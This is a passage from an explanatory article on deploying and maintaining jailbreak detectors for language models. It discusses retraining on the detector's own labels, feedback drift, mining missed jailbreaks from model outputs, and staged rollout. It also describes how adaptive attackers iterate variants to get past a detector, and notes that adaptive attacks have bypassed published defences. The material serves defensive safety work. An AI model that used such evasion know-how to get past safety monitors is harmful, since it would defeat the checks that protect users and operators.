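- When the human-labelled data covered only the first week, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels gave a TPR of 97.3% at an FPR of 0.3%, against 99.8% with human labels.
- Using only the half of the new data with the least certain predictions gave 97.8% at an FPR of 1%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained.
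- On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the collection, the retrained detector caught only 9% and 12%.

The collection also suits the method unusually well. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combine one of 76 templates with different harmful requests, so an attack that appears one week is likely to return. Jailbreaks also make up about 17% of the prompts, so at a TPR of 99.7% and an FPR of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts that the detector labels malicious are malicious. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would make about half of those labels wrong, and the detector would learn to flag more harmless inputs like the mislabelled ones.

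Barbero and colleagues saw this kind of feedback in DroidEvolver, a malware detector that also updates itself with its own predictions. Its performance stayed steady for most of a two-year test, then fell over the last four months as wrong labels worsened its predictions, which produced more wrong labels.

When a detector blocks a suspected attack, the language model never answers the prompt, so nobody learns whether the attack would have worked. Piet and colleagues use the model's answers to find attacks that the detector missed. When an answer looks harmful, their system extracts the suspected jailbreak from the prompt, combines it with ten other harmful requests and tests whether it gets the model to give several kinds of harmful answer. The system caught 40% of one of the two new kinds of attack and 59% of the other. On the main collection, it caught 81.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive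 rate of 1%, fewer than the retrained detector, so it works better as a source of new training examples than as a replacement.

### Opponents who respond

A cross-source score averages results over a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker keeps trying variants until one gets through and then reuses it. If a detector misses 5% of variants and attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 60. The successful variant can then make up most of the later attacks, which pushes the detector's TPR on live traffic well below the measured 95%.

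Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer of them. Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing does not measure robustness to attackers who adapt, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, so their results don't cover adaptive attackers either. Only a test in which people try to defeat the particular detector, with realistic knowledge and a realistic number of attempts, provides evidence about such attackers. Even if the attacks in that test fail, the testers may have given up too soon.

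Checks for unfamiliar inputs have the same limitation, since an attacker can make an attack look ordinary. Keeping records by account as well as by prompt helps to detect repeated attempts, because dozens of flagged prompts from one account are much stronger evidence than any one of them.

### Putting a detector into service

A company can find many of these problems before they do much damage by introducing the detector in stages.

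| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test on sources left out of training | Reliance on shortcuts, and how much results vary between sources | Performance on local traffic, or against adaptive attackers |
| Silent trial, in which the detector scores local traffic but blocks nothing | The number of alerts, their precision and the local FPR | Most missed attacks, or how attackers will respond to blocking |
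| Set the threshold on local benign inputs | A limit on the FPR for traffic like the sample | The TPR, or the FPR after the next change |
| Review a weighted sample of unflagged inputs | Roughly how many attacks get through, and of what kind | Rare attacks that the sample happens to miss |
| Monitor alerts, rejections and precision, and retrain when they change | Sudden changes, and gradual ones that affect many inputs | A new attack that is rare and looks familiar |

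The silent trial needs little labelling. If analysts check 400 random alerts and find that 16% are real attacks, the true precision is probably within four percentage points of that. They can then calculate the FPR by multiplying the total number of alerts by the share that are false and dividing by the number of benign inputs. The company can also submit known attacks during the trial, which tests whether the whole system works but not whether it will catch attacks nobody has thought of.

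When a monitor signals a change, the company should label some recent inputs before deciding what to do. If the detector still ranks attacks above harmless inputs, a new threshold is enough. If it doesn't, the company needs new training data. If analysts disagree about the labels, the company needs a clearer policy first. A retrained detector also needs a new threshold, because its scores may be on a different scale, and it needs retesting on the old attacks, as the results of Tehabsim and colleagues showed. The company should keep human-labelled test inputs out of the training data so it can compare the old and new versions fairly.

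There is little published evidence on how well the whole sequence works. Barbero and colleagues, Piet and colleagues, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* all replayed stored data, so their results could not show how analysts would handle the alerts or how attackers would react to being blocked.
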